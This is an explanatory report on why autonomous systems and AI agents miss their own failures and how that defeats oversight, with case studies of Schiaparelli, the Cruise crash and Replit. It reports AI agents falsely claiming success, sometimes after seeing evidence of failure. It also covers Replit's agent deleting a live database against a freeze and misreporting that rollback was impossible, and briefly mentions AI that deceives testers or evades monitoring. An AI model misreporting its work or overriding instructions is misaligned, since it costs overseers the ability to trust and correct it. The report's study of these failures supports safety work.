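# Oversight of autonomous systems that cannot detect their own failures

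## What oversight needs in order to work

A thermostat compares the temperature its sensor reads with the temperature set on its dial. Suppose the dial is set to 21 degrees and the sensor is stuck at 20. The thermostat turns the heater on. The room warms to 25 degrees, then to 30, but the sensor still reads 20, so the heater keeps running for as long as it has power. The display shows the room heating normally, one degree below its target, with no fault.

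Autonomous systems are machines and programs that choose their actions without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars, autopilots, spacecraft and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by running other software) all act on an internal model, which represents the system's state, surroundings and goal. If the model is wrong, a harmful action can be the correct one according to the model. An unrecognised failure is one that the internal model does not represent as a failure. Such failures are a problem for oversight because most ways of stopping a machine are used only after a person or a device detects a reason to use them, and designers often leave that detection to the machine itself.

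### The control loop

Control engineers use the same diagram to describe a thermostat and a spacecraft. A controller takes measurements from sensors, updates its internal model, compares the model with a goal and chooses an action. An actuator, such as a heating element or an engine valve, carries out the action. The sensors then measure the effect, which engineers call feedback, and the loop starts again.

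*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives four conditions for controlling a process: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, contain a model of it, and be able to observe its state. The stuck thermostat still has a goal, a working heater and a model of the room, but it can no longer measure the room's temperature. Nothing in the loop reveals the fault, because a working sensor could also read 20 for hours with the heater on if a window were open in January.

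Leveson calls the thermostat's internal picture of what it controls a process model. This model holds little more than the current temperature, the set temperature and perhaps a rule for how heating moves the first towards the second, whereas air traffic control needs a model with many variables. The process model is central to Leveson's account of accidents. Many accidents happen when the model no longer matches the process, so the controller gives an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, gives a sound one at the wrong moment, or stops one too late or too soon.

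Her recurring example is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals that the onboard software registered as a touchdown. The software then shut off the descent engines, which was the right action for a spacecraft that its model recorded as landed, and the spacecraft fell to the surface.

The account also applies to people. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open because he thought they were shut. He could not see them from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. The ship capsized and 193 people died.

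A model can differ from reality because feedback of that kind is missing, because designers built the model wrongly from the start, or because the controller fails to allow for delays. The controller may also mishandle feedback that does arrive. On the Ariane 5 rocket that broke up in 1996, the attitude control software treated an error message from the navigation unit as flight data, and the onboard computer steered the engine nozzles accordingly. Even a controller that works correctly has only measured values and must infer the true ones. Leveson cites a basic principle of systems theory, that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

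Oversight adds a second control loop around this one, in which the overseer, a person or a monitoring program, controls the autonomous system. The overseer also needs a model of the system it controls, and much of the feedback that keeps that model current comes from the system's own reports. If a thermostat misreads the temperature, for example, a person who relies on its display will be wrong about the temperature too.

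*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's method to this outer loop, in which a human controls a process that includes an AI system. In one of its scenarios, the conditions of use drift away from those in the training data, and the AI performs badly. Monitoring misses the change, so the human controller continues with safety procedures that suited the old conditions and has no reason to think anything is missing.

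### Broken parts, unsuitable designs and unrecognised failures

Engineers use "failure" in a narrow sense, to mean that a component does not perform the function its requirements specify. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed. They worked as designed. By the same standard, nothing failed on Mars Polar Lander. The legs produced noise that engineers expected, and the software responded to it as its specification required. Making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. The accident happened because the design worked as built but did not suit the situation, whereas the thermostat has a broken part.

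Broken parts and unsuitable designs can each cause failures that the system recognises and failures that it does not. If the wire to the thermostat's sensor snaps, the controller gets no reading, and a sensible design shows a fault code and turns the heater off. If the sensor sticks at 20, the controller's internal model registers no fault. Among the unsuitable designs, the driver who brakes too late can see that the car will not stop in time, but the lander's software mistook a false touchdown for a real one and shut off the engines, as its specification required.

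"Failure" in "unrecognised failure" therefore refers to the whole system and its consequences, not to whether a component meets its specification. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the word similarly, to mean a breach of governance or ethical standards, or real harm in the world.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, sets out computer science's definitions of faults, errors and failures. Specialists also divide failures into signalled and unsignalled ones, a distinction close to the one between recognised and unrecognised failures. An unsignalled failure may be one that the system registered but could not report, for example because the cable to the alarm was cut. A new cable fixes that, but it doesn't help with an unrecognised failure, because the system never sends an alarm.

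A system might also have a correct model of what it is doing and hide it. Barrett and colleagues list deception separately from an undetected change in conditions, and describe an AI that behaves well under test and pursues other aims once detection has become unlikely. Such deception is outside the scope of this report, which covers systems that are mistaken. Both kinds of system can produce the same clean status report, but they need different remedies. The overseer of a deceptive system has to extract accurate information despite the system's resistance. A mistaken system has no more accurate account to give, so asking for its status only returns the error. But it also does nothing to defeat a detector, so an ordinary wall thermometer is enough to reveal a thermostat's error.

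The assumption of good faith also limits some of the evidence. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. One of their methods traces how ordinary variation in everyday work can add up to a hazard without any single control failing. They note that this method assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. That assumption holds for mistaken systems, but they point out that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would break it.

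### The six steps of an intervention

An intervention is an outside action that stops, corrects or redirects a system while it runs. A reactive control, such as a kill switch or a remote operator who takes over a car in difficulty, is one that works only after someone or something has noticed a reason to use it. A complete intervention through a reactive control has six steps.

| Step | What has to happen | Who or what usually does it |
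|---|---|---|
| Notice | Something registers that the system is going wrong | Often the system, by checking itself; otherwise a person or a separate monitor |
| Signal | The news reaches whoever can decide | Often the system, through an alert or status report |
| Decide | Someone chooses to intervene, or an automatic trigger fires | A person or device outside the system |
| Transmit | The command reaches the system | A communication link, with the system's receiver at one end |
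| Act | The command takes effect | Usually the system, through its own controller and actuators |
| Reach a harmless state | The system ends up where it does no further damage | Usually the system |

Only the decision is made entirely outside the machine. A reactive control may rely on the system to notice a problem, signal it, act and reach a harmless state, even though the system's internal model is wrong.

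Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the *sine qua non* of all oversight. The thermostat's owner notices a failure by feeling hot, so the thermostat doesn't have to detect it, but this works only if somebody is in the room. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and waiting for instructions, which assumes that an observer will see that something is wrong. If the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside, the observer is gone, although the car's design hasn't changed. A separate monitor can replace the observer, unless it relies on the same sensor as the system and fails with it, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

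When an overseer acts to correct a failure, the command may not work if it passes through the faulty controller. In the thermostat example, the owner turns the dial down to 15, the thermostat compares 15 with its false reading of 20, and the heater goes off. This works only because the false reading is above the new setting. If the sensor had stuck at 5 degrees and the dial went no lower than 7, no setting would have turned the heater off. Pulling the plug would have, because the plug does not pass through the controller. Leveson reports a similar case in aviation, where a computer that had not registered the landing overrode the pilots' attempts to brake.

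A stop command can cause harm even when it takes effect, if the system has to choose where and how to stop. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it pulled over.

Every step also takes time. Leveson separates the delay before an actuator responds, the delay before the process responds to the actuator, and the interval between one sensor reading and the next. Delays of this sort add up over an intervention. If t₁ to t₆ are the durations of the six steps and T is the time from the start of the failure to the harm, the intervention prevents the harm only if

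t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ < T.

A faster link or a better-trained operator shortens the later terms. But when a system doesn't recognise its own failure, t₁, the time taken to notice the failure, has no upper limit as long as noticing depends on that system.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as an inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm. One hazard they derive for the coding agent is that a correct order to kill it arrives after the damage is done. This can happen because the organisation sees the need for the order but takes too long to decide, or because a warning has been generated but is still waiting in a queue. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring their internal agents through reviews after a session has finished, so a risk score may arrive when the agent's code is already in the codebase.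 The analysis is based on public documents and uses no operating data. It establishes that such delays can defeat a valid stop command, but gives no figure for how often they do.

### Limits that need no one to notice

A design-time constraint is a limit fixed before operation that holds whatever the internal model contains. Suppose the thermostat's heater is too small to heat the room above 28 degrees, even if it never switches off. The stuck sensor then costs the owner money and makes the room less comfortable, but does no further harm. The limit works without anyone having to notice the fault, decide what to do or transmit anything. The drawback is that the same heater may be too weak in a hard winter.

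Safety engineers tend to prefer measures of this type. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive approaches to safe design. It ranks removing hazards highest, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, along with simpler designs, looser connections between parts, and interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. It also observes that a measure can limit the consequences of an accident even if nobody foresaw the cause. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

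An interlock's rule is fixed in advance, but it can still rely on the system's internal model for its facts. Lecture slides by Leveson describe an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. The aircraft's software blocked reverse thrust in flight, where it would be dangerous. On landing, the aircraft hydroplaned on a film of water, and the software registered it as still airborne. The interlock worked as designed and withheld reverse thrust, although the aircraft was on the runway and needed to stop. Because the rule depended on a sensed state, it was only as reliable as the sensing. The undersized heater avoids this problem because its limit doesn't depend on a sensed state.

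Manheim and Homewood draw the line between "control" and "oversight" in a different place. For them, control is operational, and people exercise it before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the fact or belongs to management and governance, and it works by detection, repair and incentives. A vehicle's built-in speed limit and a shutdown procedure are both control, while a review of last month's logs is oversight. They also recognise an "active" form of oversight, in which a person monitors the system in real time and triggers a control when something goes wrong, but they stress that oversight can prevent a failure only if there is a control to trigger. They call the two together "supervision". Below, "oversight" has roughly that wider meaning, and includes stop buttons and built-in limits as well as monitoring and review.

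Manheim and Homewood also argue that fixed limits can work alone only in some settings. Control without a human watching requires designers to formalise every relevant system and every scenario in which the limits must apply. Engineers do this routinely for devices such as fuel injectors, which work too fast for human supervision. Where the context changes, or nobody has bounded what the system may do, Manheim and Homewood hold that designing such controls becomes impossible. People must keep using their judgement to cover whatever the limits leave out, and they can act only on failures that come to their attention.

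## Why a system misses its own errors

Designers give an autonomous system several ways to flag its own errors. The system can compare its measurements with its predictions, compute its confidence in a decision, or test whether an input resembles its training data. An AI agent can also review its finished work and report on it. Each of these checks catches some errors, but they tend to miss errors that have already affected the information they rely on.

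### Comparing measurements with predictions

Suppose a car's software estimates the speed at 20 metres per second and orders an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the speed sensor should read 20.1. Engineers call the gap between the reading and the prediction a residual:

r = y − ŷ

Here y is the reading and ŷ is the value the internal model predicts. Readings are noisy, so r is rarely exactly zero, and designers set a limit, say 1 metre per second, beyond which the software raises an alarm. If the sensor fails and reads 0, r is −20.1 and the alarm goes off at once.

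Now suppose the sensor reads 3 metres per second too low, and the car has no other source for its speed. Write v for the true speed and b for the sensor's bias, here −3. The reading is y = v + b. The prediction starts from earlier readings of the same sensor, so it contains the same bias, and ŷ = v + b as well. Then

r = (v + b) − (v + b) = 0.

The bias cancels out of the residual whatever its size, so a stricter limit on the residual would not help. With the cruise control set to 20, the car drives at 23, but its residual looks like that of a car with no fault.

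The alarm can detect a fault only while the fault is new. Software of this type moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading, say by a fifth of the residual. If the whole bias appears at once, the residuals run −3, −2.4, −1.9, −1.5 and −1.2, and the next one is back within the limit. At ten readings a second, the disagreement lasts half a second, so an alarm that waits for a full second of disagreement, to avoid reacting to noise, does not go off. A slow fault is harder to detect. If the sensor drifts by 0.01 metres per second with each reading, the residual settles at 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05, a twentieth of the limit, and after half a minute the speed estimate is almost 3 metres per second wrong.

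A second sensor changes the result. Add a satellite receiver that measures the speed correctly. It reads v, while the internal model still predicts v + b, so its residual is

v − (v + b) = −b = 3 metres per second.

That is three times the limit, and it stays there as long as the estimate uses only the first sensor. If the software averages the two sensors instead, its estimate is 1.5 too low, and the residuals are −1.5 for the biased sensor and +1.5 for the receiver. Both set off the alarm, but they don't show which sensor is at fault. The designers have to write a rule in advance for the software to decide that.

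### Schiaparelli

In October 2016, the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli Mars lander because of such a rule. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of ESA's inquiry board.

The lander carried an inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation and acceleration, and a radar, which measures distance to the ground. The onboard computer tracked the lander's attitude, the direction it pointed, by adding up the measured rotation over time. When the parachute opened, about three minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere, the lander swung faster than the unit could measure, and the unit flagged its reading as saturated. While the flag was set, the software calculated attitude as if the lander were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the attitude estimate was wrong by about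 165 degrees, and the internal model showed the lander nearly upside down. The swinging soon died away, however, and the lander was descending normally under its parachute.

The computer switched on the radar 56 seconds after the parachute opened, and the radar worked properly. It measures distance along its own line of sight, so the software had to convert that distance into a height:

altitude = distance × cos θ,

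where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97. With that angle, a lander 4 kilometres above the ground would compute an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

The software compared the radar's measurements with the inertial unit's and detected a mismatch that lasted more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only a radar fault as an explanation for a mismatch and had treated the attitude estimate as perfect. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so when the time allowed for the comparison ran out, the software accepted the radar's distances and kept combining them with the wrong attitude.

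Every later step followed from the negative altitude. The computer was programmed to release the parachute below a certain height, so it did. It then lit the thrusters, which it was programmed to switch off once the lander's energy, computed from height and speed, fell below a threshold. A large negative height met that condition immediately. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30, and that the lander also started the equipment meant for use on the ground. The lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up, and some 34 seconds later it hit the surface at roughly 150 metres per second.

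The inquiry board found no sign of a fault in the inertial unit and concluded that the software had performed as expected. Yet the attitude estimate implied that the lander was upside down while its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible in that position. Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple sanity checks for later missions: an altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot go from 3.7 kilometres to less than zero in one second. These checks work because they rely on facts about Mars and falling objects that hold even when the estimate is wrong.

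In hindsight, the board thought that the lander could potentially have landed even after the saturation, for instance by using the radar to work out its attitude, but this would have required different software. The board also found that the saturation flag stayed up for longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers believed it would. Nobody had measured the duration when the unit was delivered. If the flag had stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the flaw in the decision rule would probably have gone undiscovered.

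### Confidence thresholds

A system can compute a residual only if it has a measurement to compare with its prediction. Often it doesn't have one, for example when a car's software has to decide whether a shape on the road is a plastic bag or a rock. The software can instead estimate the probability that its answer is right, called its confidence, and request help if the confidence is below a threshold.

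Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Of the wrong decisions, 60 fall below the threshold and 40 above it, while 500 correct decisions also fall below it.

| | Request sent | No request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 500 | 9,400 | 9,900 |
| Wrong decisions | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 560 | 9,440 | 10,000 |

The operators receive 560 requests. If they judge all of them correctly, they prevent 60 errors. The other 40 errors never produce a request, so more staff would shorten the queue but would not prevent these errors. The operators' log omits them too, because it includes only errors that arrived with a request. To a manager who reads the log, the system will therefore appear to request help whenever it needs it.

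Raising the threshold sends some of the 40 errors to the operators, along with correct decisions that did not need review. How worthwhile this is depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the 40 errors have the same scores as thousands of correct decisions, no threshold will catch them without sending nearly everything to the operators, who have limited capacity.

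It is tempting to think that a more honest score would solve the problem. Statisticians call a score calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that of all the decisions with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten are right:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every value of c.

Calibration needs a slightly different definition for an AI agent that takes many steps, because several actions may be reasonable at any one step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines an agent as calibrated when its confidence at each step matches the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything the agent has seen so far.

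Calibration is useful, but it does not remove the 40 errors. If the 9,440 decisions above the threshold have an average confidence of 99.6 per cent, a perfectly calibrated system should still get about 38 of them wrong. The confidence score is accurate for the group as a whole but does not show which decisions are wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Developers measure it on examples set aside for testing, which usually come from the same places, weather and equipment as the training data. A confidence score of 0.99 might correspond to one error in a hundred on those examples but one in five in fog. The software computes the score the same way in both cases, and nothing in the computation ties the score to the error rate in fog.

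The formula behind many confidence scores, called softmax, makes this worse. It raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the confidences add up to 1. A classifier that sorts objects into cars, cyclists and pedestrians might give an overturned trailer raw scores of 8 for car, 2 for cyclist and 1 for pedestrian. Softmax converts these into 99.7 per cent confidence in "car", which shows only that the trailer looks much more like a car than like a cyclist or a pedestrian. The classifier has no category for anything else, so softmax divides all the confidence among those three.

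Designers therefore add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector flags inputs on which the system has low confidence, and it would miss the trailer. A better one compares the neural network's internal representation of an input, a long list of numbers, with those of the training examples, and raises an alarm if it is far from them. Designers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers, hoping that they will agree on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones.

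These detectors can also miss errors. A network learns to represent the differences that mattered in training and may discard the rest, so it can represent an input that is unusual in some other way much like a familiar one. Networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer. Every detector also needs a cut-off, which designers set using whatever unusual inputs they thought to collect. Finally, a system can still make errors on familiar inputs.

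Detecting a fault correctly doesn't help if the system then responds wrongly. Schiaparelli's saturation flag was a crude detector, and it correctly indicated that the lander was swinging faster than its inertial measurement unit could measure. The software responded by filling in the maximum rate and carrying on. According to Tolker-Nielsen, simulations before the flight had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody studied the worst case around them, and the designers never listed saturation among the events to guard against.

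### AI agents that report success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents built on language models to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. If an operator told such an agent to ask for help whenever its estimate fell below 50 per cent, it could make no request on most of the tasks it failed.

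The agents' estimates tended to separate successes from failures less well after the work was done, when the agents could look at it, than before, although the difference was not always significant. One possible reason is that an agent reviewing its own work starts from the same misunderstanding that produced it. The best-calibrated estimates came when Kaddour and colleagues told the agent to look for bugs instead of asking how likely it was to have succeeded.

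When the task ends, the agent usually writes a closing report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a report of completion that the state of the software contradicts. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, the contents of a database show whether the agent did what the user asked. False success made up 75.8 per cent of failures there among agents that explicitly signal completion. *RUIBench* (2026) reports similar figures for physical tasks in which coding agents controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1 per cent of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9 per cent, though the test used only 30 tasks.

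These percentages are shares of the failures, whereas a user sees a claim of success that may or may not be true. Suppose an agent fails 40 tasks in 100 and, as with Claude Code and the robots, reports success in 82 per cent of the failures. If it also reports all 60 of its real successes, about 33 of its 93 claims are false. An agent that fails only 5 tasks in 100, but reports success in the same share of its failures, makes about 4 false claims in 99. A more capable agent therefore gives its user fewer false reports, but each failure is just as likely to be reported as a success. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which covers agents that produce engineering drawings and models, defines separate measures for the rate of silent failures and the share of completion claims that are correct.

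Some false reports follow a check that succeeded. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a database. In one version, a process the agent could not reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 attempts at the ordinary version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly every time. In 17 attempts at the altered version, it reported the fault resolved 11 times and unresolved 6 times. Before each false report, the agent had written a test entry to the database, which succeeded because the fault had not yet returned. The measurement matched the prediction, as it did in the car with the biased sensor. The experiment used a single agent set-up and a deliberately awkward fault, so it shows how such a report can arise but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

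A check can also pass because it doesn't test for the error that occurred. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false statements in coding agents' reports and finds that 235 of them, or 69.3 per cent, overstate what the work achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the code to the project's main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update drew on a contributor's separate copy. The tests covered only the code, so they could not detect that it was in the wrong place.

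Some agents report success even after seeing evidence that they failed. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) describes trials in which agents had to put something at a given target and report when it was there. Agents falsely reported completion in 21 of 56 trials under normal conditions and in 37 of 56 with an injected fault. In 6 of the 21, the agent had read the target back, found nothing there and reported completion anyway.

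*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) shows more clearly how an agent can read such evidence and still get the report wrong. It examines 45 failed attempts at Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands to a computer. The agent was the language model Kimi K3, acting through software called openJiuwen. Of the 45 failures, 35 ended with a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of these cases, the agent had seen a discrepancy and attributed it to something outside its own work, but the work failed a test because of that discrepancy. Schiaparelli's designers made the same mistake when they built software that allowed for faults in the radar but not in the attitude estimate.

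Longer projects give a system more chances to miss its own errors. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives agents real problems in AI research. One agent described its training pipeline as "in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was meant to improve on scored 3,395. When results were poor, agents tended to blame settings or too little training time, and seldom questioned the approach.

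### Where self-checking helps

Self-checking works much better when the agent can get evidence not shaped by its own beliefs. In the ordinary version of the database repair, the test entry was good evidence, and all 17 reports were right. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) cites an audit by Advani in which the rate of false success was about ten times lower in the one domain where an independent simulator could confirm the state of the task. That domain may also differ from the others in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the other results.

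To detect its own failures, a system needs evidence about the task as a whole, not just individual actions. *RUIBench* gave robot-controlling agents automatic notice whenever an action, such as gripping an object, had failed. The share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0 per cent but did not raise the number of tasks completed, and only 2 of 32 corrections rescued a failed grip. Inaccurate checks may be part of the problem, since they agreed with human judgement on 97.3 per cent of grips but only 80.0 per cent of placements. The larger problem is that a robot can carry out each movement correctly and still leave the wrong object on the shelf.

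Somebody also has to supply the standard that a system checks its work against. In the Terminal-Bench failures, the agents checked their work against their own understanding of the requirements. *Finding the Right Fit* concludes that checking cannot replace a criterion to check against. A test suite written by someone else supplies one, so an agent that runs it compares its work with another person's understanding of the task.

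In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained small predictors on the internal representations that language models form while they work. Across three models and three sets of interactive programming tasks, these predictors forecast success better than methods based on the models' generated text. A model's internal state can therefore contain signs of failure that do not appear in its report. The models were fairly small, with at most about 14 billion parameters. The predictors also have to be trained on tasks with known outcomes, so unfamiliar inputs are a problem for them too.

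### Replit

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, had been using the agent to build an app. According to the company's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

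The agent then correctly reported that it had deleted the database against instructions, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. Other parts of the agent's account were less accurate. According to Fortune (2025), it wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although SaaStr puts the whole project at nine days. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database because the deletion had destroyed every earlier version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post, in which he wrote that Replit had been wrong and that "the rollback did work".

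The agent's explanation of its motive is harder to assess. It wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. A language model produces such an explanation in the same way as any other text, so the explanation is not a measurement of what happened inside the model when it issued the command. The empty queries may well have contributed, but only a log of the agent's inputs and commands could establish that.

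Lemkin and his company call the agent's false statements lies, but there is a simpler explanation for the one about the rollback. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SaaStr agrees that it lacked the documentation on backups. An agent without that information could easily give a confident wrong answer without intending to mislead. This doesn't explain Lemkin's other complaints, which include invented data and false test results. Nearly all the evidence on those comes from one customer's posts, and it doesn't settle whether the agent was mistaken or concealing something.

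The agent's wrong answer about the rollback nearly did more damage than the deletion because, SaaStr writes, it almost convinced the company that the data was gone for good. If asked again, the agent would still have lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. Lemkin discovered the error by trying the rollback. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statement and found out that it was wrong. Replit has since given the agent access to the documentation, which should prevent that particular mistake. It has also separated development databases from live ones, so an agent working in development can no longer reach live data.

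## How a wrong internal model blocks intervention

People outside a system can notice a failure that the system's own checks miss. Their intervention may still fail, because at some point it usually has to pass through the system. A wrong internal model can block it there in four ways:

- The system sends no request for help, or sends one and carries on without waiting for an answer.
- It misreads or ignores a signal from outside, whether the signal is evidence (a bump under the wheels) or an order. A Waymo robotaxi, for example, tried to pass a police traffic break, and theorists have a formal model of an agent whose mistaken beliefs lead it to ignore a shutdown order.
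- It starts a fallback manoeuvre that would suit a different situation.
- It gives its overseers a picture drawn from the same wrong model, so they look for the wrong problem or for none.

Several of these happened together in two well-documented accidents, one involving a robotaxi with nobody aboard and support staff several hundred miles away, and the other an airliner with two pilots at the controls.

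### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco, next to a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars pulled away. A woman then started crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and moved off again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

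Most of the public evidence about the car's software comes from Cruise (2024), a regulatory filing that includes two investigations the company commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timings into one sequence. The table gives the times of the main events, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

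| Time (s) | What happened | What the car's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing; the car is doing about 5.5 mph | She will be clear of the lane in time, so the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane, and the Nissan is approaching | Both paths, but no possible collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | A car and a pedestrian; steady tracking of her ends 0.9 seconds later |
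| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | No order to brake yet |
| −0.25 | The car is doing 19.1 mph | Occupied space ahead; it orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | An anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | The car stops | An unacceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off with her underneath | A pullover in progress |
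| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | A traction control event |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to the car | A pullover in progress |
| 5.8 | The drag continues | A mismatch in wheel speeds, which it treats as a vehicle fault |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs | A stop because of that fault |

The car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph.

The software registered the collision immediately but got its location wrong. It located impacts by looking up where it had tracked nearby objects just before. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this made no difference to what the car did next, because after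 a collision its rules treated any object other than a vehicle as a person.

Those rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, but the software had recorded a side impact, for which they required the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software started driving to reach it. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. It adds that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

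Cruise's remote staff in Arizona intervened only when a car sent a request, and did not drive the cars or supervise them continuously. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, notes that the car did send a request after this crash, but its software began the pullover without waiting for guidance. By the time staff connected, the car may have been moving for up to three seconds. One operator recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Their accounts come from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed neither operator. If the accounts are right, the video gave staff good reason to keep the car where it was.

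There was too little time to complete the six steps of an intervention. The drag began 1.83 seconds after the wrong classification, and connecting alone may have taken up to 5 seconds. Better staff could not have intervened in time. Exponent estimates that attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expect, but this car stood still for only 0.05 seconds.

Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. This would give the remote staff as much time to respond as the car is programmed to wait. The internal model would not need to have the person's location, because the software only has to register that the car has hit something that may be a person, which it did at once.

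Cruise's remedy was to correct the model. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes an update to the collision detection software and states that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. It estimates that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Since the fleet had driven only a little over 5 million miles, that estimate rests on simulations and a review of past driving, not on a count of such crashes. The update corrects a known error, while a rule to wait would also cover undiscovered errors in locating a person.

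The first material that the car sent to its overseers did not show the drag. Staff received a three-second clip of the collision within seconds and a 14-second clip a few minutes later, but neither included the pullover. Both clips covered the event that the software had registered as a collision, although they may have left out the drag simply because they were short. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor and raised the rating to major about two hours after it happened. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath, which he had worked out from data at the remote assistance centre.

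People were responsible for much of that delay. The remote staff had seen at least part of the crash, but what they knew did not reach the managers handling it. The software's errors also do not explain why the communications team kept telling reporters later that morning that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, when senior managers already knew that the car had dragged her.

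### The minimal risk condition

According to the recall report, the pullover manoeuvre was meant to reduce both safety risks and "other disruption". A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, and San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Koopman thinks that criticism of stranded cars may have led Cruise to make the pullover immediate, but the published investigation gives no motive beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

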